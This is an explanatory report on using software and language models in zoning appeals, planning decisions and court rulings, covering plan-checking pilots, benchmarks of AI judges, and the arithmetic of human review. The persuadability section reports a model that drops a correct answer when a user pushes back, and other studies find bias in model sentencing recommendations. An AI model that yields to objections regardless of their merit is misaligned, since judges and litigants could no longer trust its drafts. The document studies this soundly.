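An official first checks a building plan against measurable limits, such as the building's height and its setback, which is the distance between a wall and the boundary. Someone may then appeal the decision. American towns usually send appeals to a board of local residents, and either the owner or a neighbour who thinks the official was wrong to issue a permit can bring one. In England, an applicant whom the council has refused can appeal to a planning inspector, a professional who decides on the government's behalf. Neighbours there cannot appeal, but they can ask a court to review whether the council acted lawfully.

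The homeowner with the sloping lot failed the first stage because her kitchen wall would stand seven feet from the boundary instead of the required ten. Nobody disputes the measurement. She now has to persuade the board that the people who wrote the rule did not have a lot like hers in mind.

### The hardship test and the planning balance

Most American variance law descends from a model statute that the US Department of Commerce published in the 1920s. The statute let a board grant a variance from a zoning ordinance if, because of "special conditions", enforcing the ordinance literally would cause "unnecessary hardship". The variance also had to respect the spirit of the ordinance and could not be contrary to the public interest.

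States have since developed their own versions. New York applies a strict test to an owner who wants to use land in a way zoning forbids, such as opening a shop on a residential street. She must show that no permitted use would give her a reasonable return, that this hardship is peculiar to her property, that the shop would not change the essential character of the neighbourhood, and that she did not create the hardship.

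The kitchen extension needs relief only from a measurement, so in New York the board weighs the benefit to the owner against the harm to the neighbourhood. It considers how large the departure is, whether she could get what she wants another way, and how the extension would affect the neighbourhood and its physical surroundings. It also considers whether she created the difficulty herself, but that alone need not defeat her appeal. Some other states are stricter about measurements too.

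An English inspector starts from the council's development plan, which contains its adopted policies on building. By statute he must follow the plan unless other relevant considerations justify departing from it. The plan might have no ten-foot rule, only a policy that extensions should not unacceptably harm neighbours' living conditions. The inspector gives each benefit and harm a weight, such as "limited" or "substantial", and decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Planners call this the planning balance. Courts decide which considerations are relevant, but normally leave their weight to the inspector.

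National policy can limit an inspector's discretion. Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70* (2026) describes a 2026 High Court case in which an inspector had dismissed an appeal over a large employment site near Banbury, mainly because of congestion. The judge held that the inspector had acted unlawfully by giving the congestion substantial weight after finding that it would not be "severe", the level at which national policy allowed refusal because of traffic. Software might have spotted this inconsistency because it was in the text of the decision, but deciding whether the congestion was severe took judgment.

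### The kitchen extension, question by question

Suppose the homeowner's town uses New York's balancing test. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how far measurements could help the board reach a decision.

| Question | What software could work out | What the board would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wall too close to the boundary? | It is three feet too close | Nothing, if the drawings are right |
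| Is the slope peculiar to her lot? | Her lot slopes at 25 per cent, and the street averages 15 | Whether that difference is large enough |
| Could she build at the back instead? | A retaining wall would add $60,000 | Whether it is reasonable to expect her to pay that |
| What would the neighbour lose? | Fifty minutes of direct sun in midwinter | Whether the lost sun matters more than the kitchen |
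| Would the street change? | Most houses nearby have wider gaps between them | Whether one narrower gap would spoil its character |

Software can fill in a number for every row, but that answers only the first question. Some of the relevant facts are also missing from the drawings. The neighbour might tell the board that the fence on the plan is not on the true boundary, or that the shaded window belongs to the room where her bedridden father spends his days. If somebody wrote both statements down, a language model could take them into account and draft a plausible balance of the competing interests, but somebody would still have to visit the site to check the fence.

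### Plan checks in Los Angeles

After the fires of January 2025, LA County launched a pilot of eCheck, an Archistar program that compares building plans with zoning rules (LA County, 2025). The county offered it to owners of fire-damaged single-family homes in two communities. Owners upload their drawings and receive a report that goes through the rules clause by clause. The city of Los Angeles tested its own version, which *City launches beta testing* (Los Angeles Mayor's Office) describes as optional.

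For a "like-for-like" rebuild, the software checks whether the new house exceeds the old one's height or footprint by more than 10 per cent. A house that was 20 feet high and covered 1,500 square feet could rise to 22 feet and cover 1,650. According to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), the software also checks setbacks, floor area, room sizes, ceiling heights and windows. It can't yet check structural calculations, energy documents or plumbing and electrical plans, and the county still wants humans to review the software's reports.

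Archistar claims in a presentation that its software cuts the usual three or more technical reviews to one, and that some cities allow fully automated approval. Los Angeles does not allow this. LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (March 2026) still described the county's building-code checks as a pilot for fire rebuilds. Neither presentation gives an error rate. If the program wrongly passes a plan, the planner who reviews the report may catch the mistake. A wrong failure could be harder to detect, because the owner might redesign her house to pass the check without asking a planner.

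The homeowner's extension would correctly fail this kind of check. Whether the software treats her fairly then depends on what its report includes. If the report mentions variances, she would know to go to the board, but if it lists only the violation, she might give up.

### England's planning assistant

In England, AI is closer to the discretionary part of the work, because councils often have to weigh benefits and harms when they first decide on an extension. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) announced an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty for a tool to assist planning officers. Trials began in May 2026. The tool, now called PlanAssist, checks that an application is complete, looks for restrictions such as protected trees, compares the proposal with local and national policy, and searches for neighbours'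 objections. It then drafts a report, with citations, that the officer can edit.

The early results come from the developer. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that PlanAssist reduced assessment times by up to 58 per cent, which suggests that this was the best result rather than the average. Officers in the three trial councils approved more than 70 per cent of PlanAssist's reports without changes, according to company figures in OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right, and a high share of unchanged reports is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

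Twelve more councils will try PlanAssist on real applications for twelve months. If the trial goes well, the government wants to offer it throughout England by the end of 2027, though councils won't have to use it. The tool is meant to cut the average time for a household application from eight weeks to four. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* reports that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision.

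Rules that took effect on 31 October 2026 limit elected councillors' power to "call in" an application so that a committee decides it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, objects that this weakens local democracy, according to WiredGov's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026). Where both changes apply, an unelected officer will decide with the help of an AI-written report, and councillors will have less opportunity to intervene.

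### How accurately language models read the rules

Better evidence on accuracy comes from economists who wanted a national dataset of housing rules. In *The Costs of Housing Regulation*, Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, to answer questions about towns' zoning codes. Many codes were too long for the model to read at once, so a search program split them into short passages and selected those most relevant to each question. The researchers also broke some questions into steps. For example, to find the longest street frontage a town requires for a single-family house, the model first listed the districts that allow such houses.

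The researchers tested the method on 30 Massachusetts towns they had set aside for testing. The model answered 96 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its numerical answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' answers. Without the extra steps, instructions and background information, the figures were 83.5 per cent and 0.72. In a separate check on 30 Californian municipalities, the model was correct about 89 per cent of the time on the physical dimensions of buildings and lots. The researchers had first excluded ambiguous cases, such as rules that differed for corner lots.

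These results are impressive for a dataset but would be less reassuring in a permit office. A correlation does not measure how many answers are right. If a model read every setback as two feet too long, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every answer was wrong. The 96 per cent may also be slightly too high. The researchers rechecked the experts' 2004 answers only where the model disagreed, so a mistake that the model shared with the experts counted as correct.

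Small error rates also add up. If a plan check depended on ten yes-or-no readings, each independently 96 per cent reliable, all ten would be right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.96 to the tenth power). Researchers can reasonably leave out the ambiguous rules, but an owner whose corner lot falls under one still needs an answer.

Newer models are much stronger in general, so these error rates may already be out of date, but newer models still make errors. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong* (2026) tested twelve models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. The proprietary models got about 80 to 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write their own answers, human experts rated accuracy at around 50 to 70 per cent and found major problems in most responses.

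A town could avoid much of this risk by having a person check once how the software interprets each rule, before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, if the software misinterprets a setback rule, the same error affects every owner in the district.

### AI in the appeal itself

Appellants, objectors and councils now use language models to prepare their cases. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* allows this in England and Wales, but they must declare it, explain what they used AI for and what checks they made, and take responsibility for accuracy. Spellcheckers and other routine tools are exempt. A council that uses AI to summarise residents' letters must also send the originals, because the summary might leave out something the inspector has to consider. Improper use can count as unreasonable behaviour, which may lead to an order to pay costs.

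The rules have not stopped poor submissions. Writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, Haycock (2026) says in *AI In Planning Casework* that AI-assisted objections are "invariably extremely lengthy", carry no declaration and contain factual errors. Some cite invented policies or court cases, according to the Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. These are practitioners' impressions, and neither source measures how common the problem is.

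The opinion piece *How AI is slowing down the planning system* points out that even a worthless objection takes time, because planning officers must read and record it. Haycock notes that a hundred poor arguments are unlikely to carry much weight, while one good point can affect the decision. But somebody has to find the good point, and he sees growing use of AI to summarise the submissions. If a neighbour's remark about a fence is on page 40 of an AI-written letter, a summary might omit it.

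Appeal bodies use AI for supporting work. The Planning Inspectorate had looked into using it to redact documents and analyse casework data, and had tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to UKAuthority's *Planning Inspectorate explores use of AI* (2025). Under the Scottish Government's *Planning and Environmental Appeals*, staff may use AI to support casework for approved purposes. As of early November 2026, no zoning board or planning inspectorate appears to have delegated an appeal decision to software.

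### What boards do with their discretion

A local board can hear facts that nobody thought to put in a database, and its members may know the street. But the people who come to its hearings don't represent the town as a whole. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer examined the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts for *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019). About 15 per cent of the comments on proposed housing supported it, and more than 60 per cent opposed it. Speakers were older than other residents and more likely to own their homes. A kitchen extension would probably provoke less opposition than new housing, but the board would still hear mainly from people with the time and confidence to attend.

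Studies of variance boards have been unflattering for decades. Jesse Dukeminier and Clyde Stapleton subtitled their 1962 study of the board in Lexington, Kentucky, "A Case Study in Misrule" because the board so often ignored the legal requirements for a variance. David Owens surveyed local governments in North Carolina for *The Zoning Variance* (2004) and found that boards granted roughly seven in ten requests.

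Owners with hopeless cases may never apply, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is lax. The rate is more worrying when the board also gives weak reasons, because outsiders then can't tell whether an owner won because the lot was difficult or because the owner was well connected. In 2019 a Boston city official, John Lynch, pleaded guilty to taking a $50,000 bribe from a developer to influence a zoning board member's vote. One case doesn't show how common favouritism is, but favouritism is easier to hide when the test for approval is vague and the board gives weak reasons.

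Software could help the board without deciding anything. Before the homeowner's hearing, a program could find earlier decisions on steep lots and show how the board had treated each owner. The board could still depart from the pattern, but it would know it was doing so.

### Approval as of right

A town can also remove discretion without predicting anything. If its ordinance allows a development "as of right", the official must approve any plan that meets the published rules, and no board weighs the merits. The council could, for example, allow side walls to stand seven feet from the boundary on any lot that slopes by more than 20 per cent at the back. The homeowner would then get her permit at the first stage, and a plan-checking program would only need to measure the slope and the distance to the boundary. In England, "permitted development" rights similarly let owners build many small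 extensions without applying for planning permission.

The alternative is to train an outcome predictor on the board's past variances and approve the plans it scores highly. That might produce the same answer for this kitchen, but the model would also learn the board's bad habits, such as favouring owners who hire a lawyer. With the slope rule, the homeowner can look up in advance what she has to do to qualify, which she could not do with the model, and she knows which councillors voted for the rule. Past variances are still useful for writing such a rule. If the board has approved nearly every request from a steep lot, and those approvals look sensible, the council has good reason to put the exception in the ordinance.

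California has tried as-of-right approval on a large scale for small second homes on existing lots. State law requires cities to approve, without a hearing, those that meet fixed standards, and annual permits rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2016 to more than 20,000 in 2022. The state also relaxed parking and setback requirements and reduced fees, so the end of hearings explains only part of the increase.

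Much of the harm from such a rule falls on the neighbour, who would lose her fifty minutes of winter sun without any chance to object to this particular extension. She could have spoken when the council debated the slope rule, but she probably didn't know then that it would affect her. An owner whose problem is a buried stream instead of a slope would still have to ask the board for a variance.

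## Language models that draft or decide rulings

A language model can take in a whole case file, so it could try to weigh facts that a formula or a plan checker has no field for. It writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. When a court asks it for a complete ruling, the same process produces both the award and the reasons for it.

### From the case file to a signed ruling

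If the judge in the dismissed worker's case wants a draft, somebody at the court first decides which documents to give the model. If a clerk uploads the contract and the pleadings but leaves out the emails in which the employer coaxed the worker away from a secure job, the draft can't take them into account. The form of the evidence matters too. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on criminal cases that included audio recordings. When a written description replaced the audio, one system's average score fell from 81 to 57 per cent.

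The court then writes the instructions. "Write reasons for an award of fourteen months" leaves the decision with the judge, while "decide this case" gives it to the model. Instructions can also change the result in ways nobody intended. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five models whether a company should break a contract when a better deal comes along and it can fully compensate the other side. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more likely to recommend breach and others less likely.

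The choice of model mattered even more. Without that instruction, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were advising a client, not ruling on a case, but a court choosing between them would also be choosing whether to treat a contract as a promise to perform or as an option to pay instead.

Developers also withdraw models. The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* points out that the model that handled a case may be gone before the appeal is heard. An appeal court could still review the written ruling, as it does when a judge has retired. But nobody could give the same model the missing emails and see whether the award changed, unless the court had kept a working copy. A court can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, but not of a model that runs only on the developer's computers.

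Finally, the judge edits the draft and signs it. Readers cannot tell from the published ruling whether she rethought the award or only corrected a date.

### Two experiments with federal judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice given a language model a test that American federal judges had already taken. In the first, described in *Judge AI* (2025), OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and 31 judges each played an appeal judge in a war-crimes case. The case was a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

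The experiment used four versions of the case file, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken the same test behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions but could not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

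With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges can have read each version, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how strongly sympathy influenced them.

The second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the invented case, two drivers from the same state had a car accident in another state, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Klerman and Spamann varied where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts follow a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both drivers lived. They also varied the place of the accident and whether the plaintiff or the defendant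 was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in 100 per cent of cases and the judges in 52 per cent. Sympathy had no detectable effect on either. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper.

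Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but other models did worse. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 92 per cent, OpenAI's o4-mini 79 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing between two states. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 four months before GPT-5, so if a court had tested the older model in the spring of 2025, its conclusion would have been out of date by the autumn.

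The perfect score covers one narrow question with two possible answers. Klerman and Spamann's work was in print before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model may have learned the expected answer in training. Many federal judges would leave the research for such a question to a clerk, so the test is a poor measure of what judges do well.

### Are the judges' departures a strength?

Posner and Saran argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, and they do not conclude that the model is the better judge. In a passage from the first paper, quoted in Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*, they explain that judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally, socially or politically bad result. This is Aristotle's idea of equity. If it explains the judges' answers, the model lacks the ability that makes people value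 discretion.

The choice-of-law experiment gives little support to the claim that judges depart from the law to avoid bad results. If they did, their departures should correlate with something that makes a result bad, and they did not correlate with sympathy. The judges may instead have thought one state's law fairer than the other's. The experiment can't rule that out, because the two courts' tests differ in content as well as strictness. In South Dakota, some of the "errors" may not have been errors, since a standard leaves a judge some room to decide that the place of the accident matters more. Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, yet some judges departed from it anyway. Posner has since said that the judges occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Such mistakes probably explain a good part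 of the 48 per cent.

Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges in the war-crimes experiment, which looks more like equity, but the experiment doesn't show that they responded to the right things. A defendant can seem sympathetic because he is sorry for what he did, or because he is educated and reminds the judge of her son. A judge who responds to remorse may be correcting a harsh rule, but one who responds to education is giving an advantage to people who already have several.

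A fairer test would mix ordinary cases with a few in which the rule clearly gives a bad result, and check whether judges depart from the rule only in those few. The unusual notice awards in Canada are some evidence that judges can do this. Experiments with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash give reason to doubt that models can. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly, while human participants balanced the two.

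Posner attributes this to models learning from what he calls the "official story" of law. Judicial opinions present a decision as the product of legal reasoning and leave out whatever else moved the judge, just as Cox's judge left out the coin flip. A model trained on millions of such opinions would learn how judges justify rulings but not when they bend the rules. Developers' safeguards may push it the same way. Posner thinks judges will mostly use AI behind the scenes. For a case that could go either way, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

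### Closer to the average judge

A model that gives nearly the same sentence every time is attractive if judges who read the same file give very different sentences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Gazal Ayal and colleagues (2026) asked 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Gazal Ayal and colleagues suggest that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

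They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and treat the average as a minimum standard. Suppose five judges choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always chooses 7 years differs by one year, so it does better than the judges on this measure.

| If the right sentence were | The five judges' average error | Error of a program that always says 7 |
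|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The average of a group of judges' rulings is never further from the truth than the individual rulings typically are, which is a real argument for a program that matches that average exactly. A program that misses the average slightly can be further from the truth than the judges typically are, as the last row shows. When all the judges err in the same direction, averaging removes none of the error.

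Because the study covered only two cases, it also can't show how the models would treat an unusual defendant. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study that used real court data, found that the sentences models gave correlated strongly with the actual ones and that different models gave similar answers. This agreement between models is encouraging for equal treatment, but it means a court could not rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

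A model can give consistent rulings across repeated runs and still be influenced by facts that should make no difference. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, mainly in scenarios where sexual orientation was relevant to the story. Changing the prompt reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

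### JusticeAxis and the court's own judgment

For JusticeAxis, Tu and colleagues collected 256 completed criminal cases from 18 countries, all with recordings released by courts or public agencies, and used 128 for the final evaluation. A model receives the audio, images and text, along with statutes that might apply and comparable precedents. It has to choose the charge, the type of outcome and the sentence, and give reasons.

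Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. The first records the court's actual decision. The second applies the matching statute rigidly and ignores the circumstances. The third argues from the story of the case, using legal grounds that the record doesn't support. In the case of the stolen phone, a rigid judgment might impose the usual prison term for robbery even though the shove was slight. An ungrounded judgment might acquit the man because the shop could afford the loss, which is not a legal defence.

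Tu and colleagues base this on Dworkin's picture of discretion as an area inside a belt of restriction. An ungrounded judgment leaves the belt, while a rigid one never uses the space inside it. They measure which of the three judgments a model's result is closest to, comparing the type of outcome and the length of the sentence. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of cases out of 128:

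| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment | Sentence exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | 109 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | 95 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 85 | 15 | 28 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 70 | 19 | 39 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 44 | 26 | 58 | 23 |

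GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 93.75 per cent of cases, and seven of its eight misses were too rigid. The open models missed far more often, usually because they relied on unsupported grounds. Eight misses are too few to say much about GPT-5.6 alone, and Gemini's seven to five could easily be chance. Across the four commercial models, though, 39 of 53 misses were on the rigid side, which fits what Posner and Saran found. (The same difficult cases may account for several of them.)

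The results also suggest that formalism matters less in everyday sentencing than the war-crimes experiment implied. A court may lawfully consider how hard the man shoved the guard, and the commercial models seem to have handled such circumstances well. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4o ignored the defendant's likeability, which the law didn't require it to consider.

The software around a model can change how it fails. Tu and colleagues built JusticeAgent, in which separate copies of a model establish each element of the offence and another copy decides the case using only those findings, the statute and lessons about what courts have done in similar circumstances. With JusticeAgent, Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the court in 109 cases, compared with 70 without it, and most of its remaining misses were rigid ones. A court that buys a drafting tool should therefore test the whole tool, because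 its score may be very different from that of the model inside it.

However, the benchmark counts the court's judgment as correct even where the court was wrong. Suppose a court convicted a man because of a false confession, and a model detected the problem and acquitted him. JusticeAxis would record a miss and may well class it as ungrounded. The 18 countries also punish similar conduct differently, so a model gets full marks for matching each country's courts, whether they are harsh or lenient. Because the benchmark compares only outcomes, a model that reached the right sentence for a bad reason would count as closest to the court. Some models may also have been trained on the cases, although the researchers changed the participants' names.

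Agreement with courts still has some value, because people need to be able to predict how a court will treat them. A model that contradicted established sentencing in half its cases would be unfair to defendants, whatever its other merits. But a high score doesn't show that the model's sentences are just, in the same way that matching prosecutors' charges didn't show that the Pudong program's charges were just. To test that, researchers would need cases with independent evidence of the right answer, such as convictions that DNA tests later overturned.

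Some philosophers of law think that even a perfect score would not be enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would still be relying on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that anyone, or any computer, can produce words about a statute or contract, but supporters of AI interpretation have yet to explain what would make those words a legitimate interpretation. Volokh's test doesn't settle this, because a judge's authority to impose her ruling comes from her appointment, not from how well she writes.

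### How far a good advocate can sway a model

Hearing the parties would be pointless if a judge couldn't be persuaded, but the better lawyer shouldn't always win. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where models fall between those extremes. They took fifteen appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, reading the facts and one argument per side for each decision.

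Every advocate argued both sides of every case. If arguments made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other, and n is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

Advocates could sway all twenty set-ups. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 67 per cent of the time before one version of Gemini 3 Pro and about 90 per cent before a DeepSeek model. Advocates did slightly better when they had seen the arguments from the real case, so some of their influence came from legal content as well as style, which is healthy. Good lawyers also sway human judges, and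 the win rates alone don't show that models are worse.

The effect of argument order is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis reran some contests with the same arguments in reverse order, and the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of them, depending on the model and setting. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best result, the outcome of roughly one hard case in nine depended on which side's argument came first. (The researchers had to switch to this model partway through the study because Google withdrew its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.) GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the worst result in its fastest setting. In the main experiment, the same set-up was hard to persuade, apparently because it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

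A court could reduce this problem by running each case through the model in both orders and sending it to a judge without a draft whenever the results differ. That wouldn't remove the stronger advocate's advantage or stop a wealthy litigant from testing hundreds of versions of a brief on the same model.

Some models also change their answers when the user argues against them. Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against the answer it had reached earlier. In one setting it changed its answer 11 per cent of the time when it saw only the argument, but 55 per cent when the prompt also included its earlier answer, as it would in a conversation. A model may therefore agree with a judge who objects to its draft, whether or not her objection is good. GPT-5.1 did not show this weakness.

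### Courts and arbitrators that use the software

Courts have mostly tried drafting tools on large numbers of similar cases. Frankfurt's local court, which hears thousands of claims from airline passengers, tested a program called Frauke before the current generation of language models. Frauke extracted the flight details from the file and suggested passages from earlier rulings, and the judge decided what to use. European law sets the compensation at €250, €400 or €600 according to distance, so judges have little discretion in these cases, except on questions such as whether "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay.

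In 2023, Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the island's courts, announced a tool to draft rulings in criminal cases of drink-driving and of helping fraudsters. It postponed the trial run after critics objected. In mainland China, the Shenzhen Intermediate Court has a system that covers 85 steps in a case and almost all civil and commercial disputes, according to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025). The paper also reports that court managers have deep concerns about the system.

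Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of an AI judge, never existed. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia was building it to decide claims of up to €7,000. The country's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing one, and that it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps in routine debt claims. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux* still repeats the story as fact.

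Software has come closer to deciding cases in private arbitration, where both sides can agree to accept it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award before it becomes final. The association's head, Bridget McCormack, was previously chief justice of Michigan, where she reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked important evidence. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that she argues an AI decision-maker would also make mistakes but would never lack time for its cases.

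A private company makes larger claims for its product, Arbitrus. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Because they built it, the claim about quality needs independent testing. They also expect mass private arbitration to gradually outcompete public courts. If that happened, courts would publish fewer rulings, and later models would have fewer examples of how judges respond to new kinds of dispute.

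American judges have started using AI without waiting for an official system. Posner's lecture cites surveys in which a majority of federal judges reported using AI tools, though that could mean anything from searching for cases to drafting opinions. Support was low in earlier surveys, with Zhang and Xu reporting that only 9 per cent of US judges thought courts should use language models. They give the share who were unsure as 68 per cent in one place and 58 per cent in another, so those figures are best treated as approximate.

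Some judges have used language models openly and for limited purposes. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge, described asking a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, but the court decided the case on other grounds. Other uses became public only because they went wrong. In 2025 two federal trial judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used AI tools in preparing them. In a footnote to a February 2026 opinion, a federal appeals court criticised another trial judge's use of AI. Judge Edith Jones, quoting Grassley, wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (Legal Tech Monitor, *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use*, 2026).

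In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) considers judges' current options unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the leading models. Before any litigant depends on a model, judges could rerun closed cases with a document missing or the arguments in reverse order and see how often the result changes.

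## Human review of the machine's recommendation

Courts and governments that adopt software usually promise that it will only recommend and that a person will decide. Britain's senior judges say that AI should support judicial decisions and not replace them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). England's planning assistant and the American Arbitration Association's construction arbitrator come with the same safeguard. The reasoning behind it, which Solove and Matsumi call the "Better Together Argument", is that software gives the official more information, which should lead to better decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *State v. Loomis*, when it held that a COMPAS score gave the sentencing judge "more complete information".

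The argument overlooks the fact that a reviewer who can correct a bad recommendation can also spoil a good one.

### When a second look reduces errors

Suppose a program recommends whether to release a defendant, and a judge reviews every recommendation. Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the judge catches, and w the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. The final error rate is:

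e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The errors left after review include the program's mistakes that the judge misses and the new mistakes she adds. If the program's error rate is 5 per cent, it gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A judge who catches 40 per cent of these leaves 30. If she also overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 47.5 new mistakes. The final error rate is 7.75 per cent, so the court would have done better without review.

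Review helps only if more than half of the judge's overrides are right, which means w must be below ec/(1 − e), or about 2.1 per cent in this example. She overrides 67.5 recommendations per 1,000, and only 20 of those overrides are right.

| Reviewer of a program that is wrong 5% of the time | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs overturned (w) | Final errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50 |
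| The judge above | 40% | 5% | 77.5 |
| Equally observant, but slower to intervene | 40% | 1% | 39.5 |
| Very observant, but quick to intervene | 80% | 5% | 57.5 |

The last reviewer catches four-fifths of the program's mistakes but also overturns some of its correct recommendations. Because correct recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones, the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix.

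As software becomes more accurate, it is harder for a judge's review to improve the results. If a program is wrong 30 per cent of the time and a judge catches 40 per cent of its errors, she can overturn up to 17 per cent of its correct outputs before she adds more errors than she removes. If the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time and she catches the same share of errors, the limit is about 0.4 per cent. A reviewer whose judgment stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the software improves.

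The formula counts every error equally, so a court that considered a needless jailing much worse than a missed hearing would have to give it more weight. The formula also requires someone to know which recommendations were wrong. That is possible, with effort, for missed court dates, but much less clearly so when a zoning board has to judge hardship.

### Do judges' overrides improve bail decisions?

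*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in America to introduce a pretrial risk score. Judges there saw the score with a recommendation to release or detain, and they often overrode the recommendation. They were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, so it is harder to defend a bad override by saying that the judge had some other aim.

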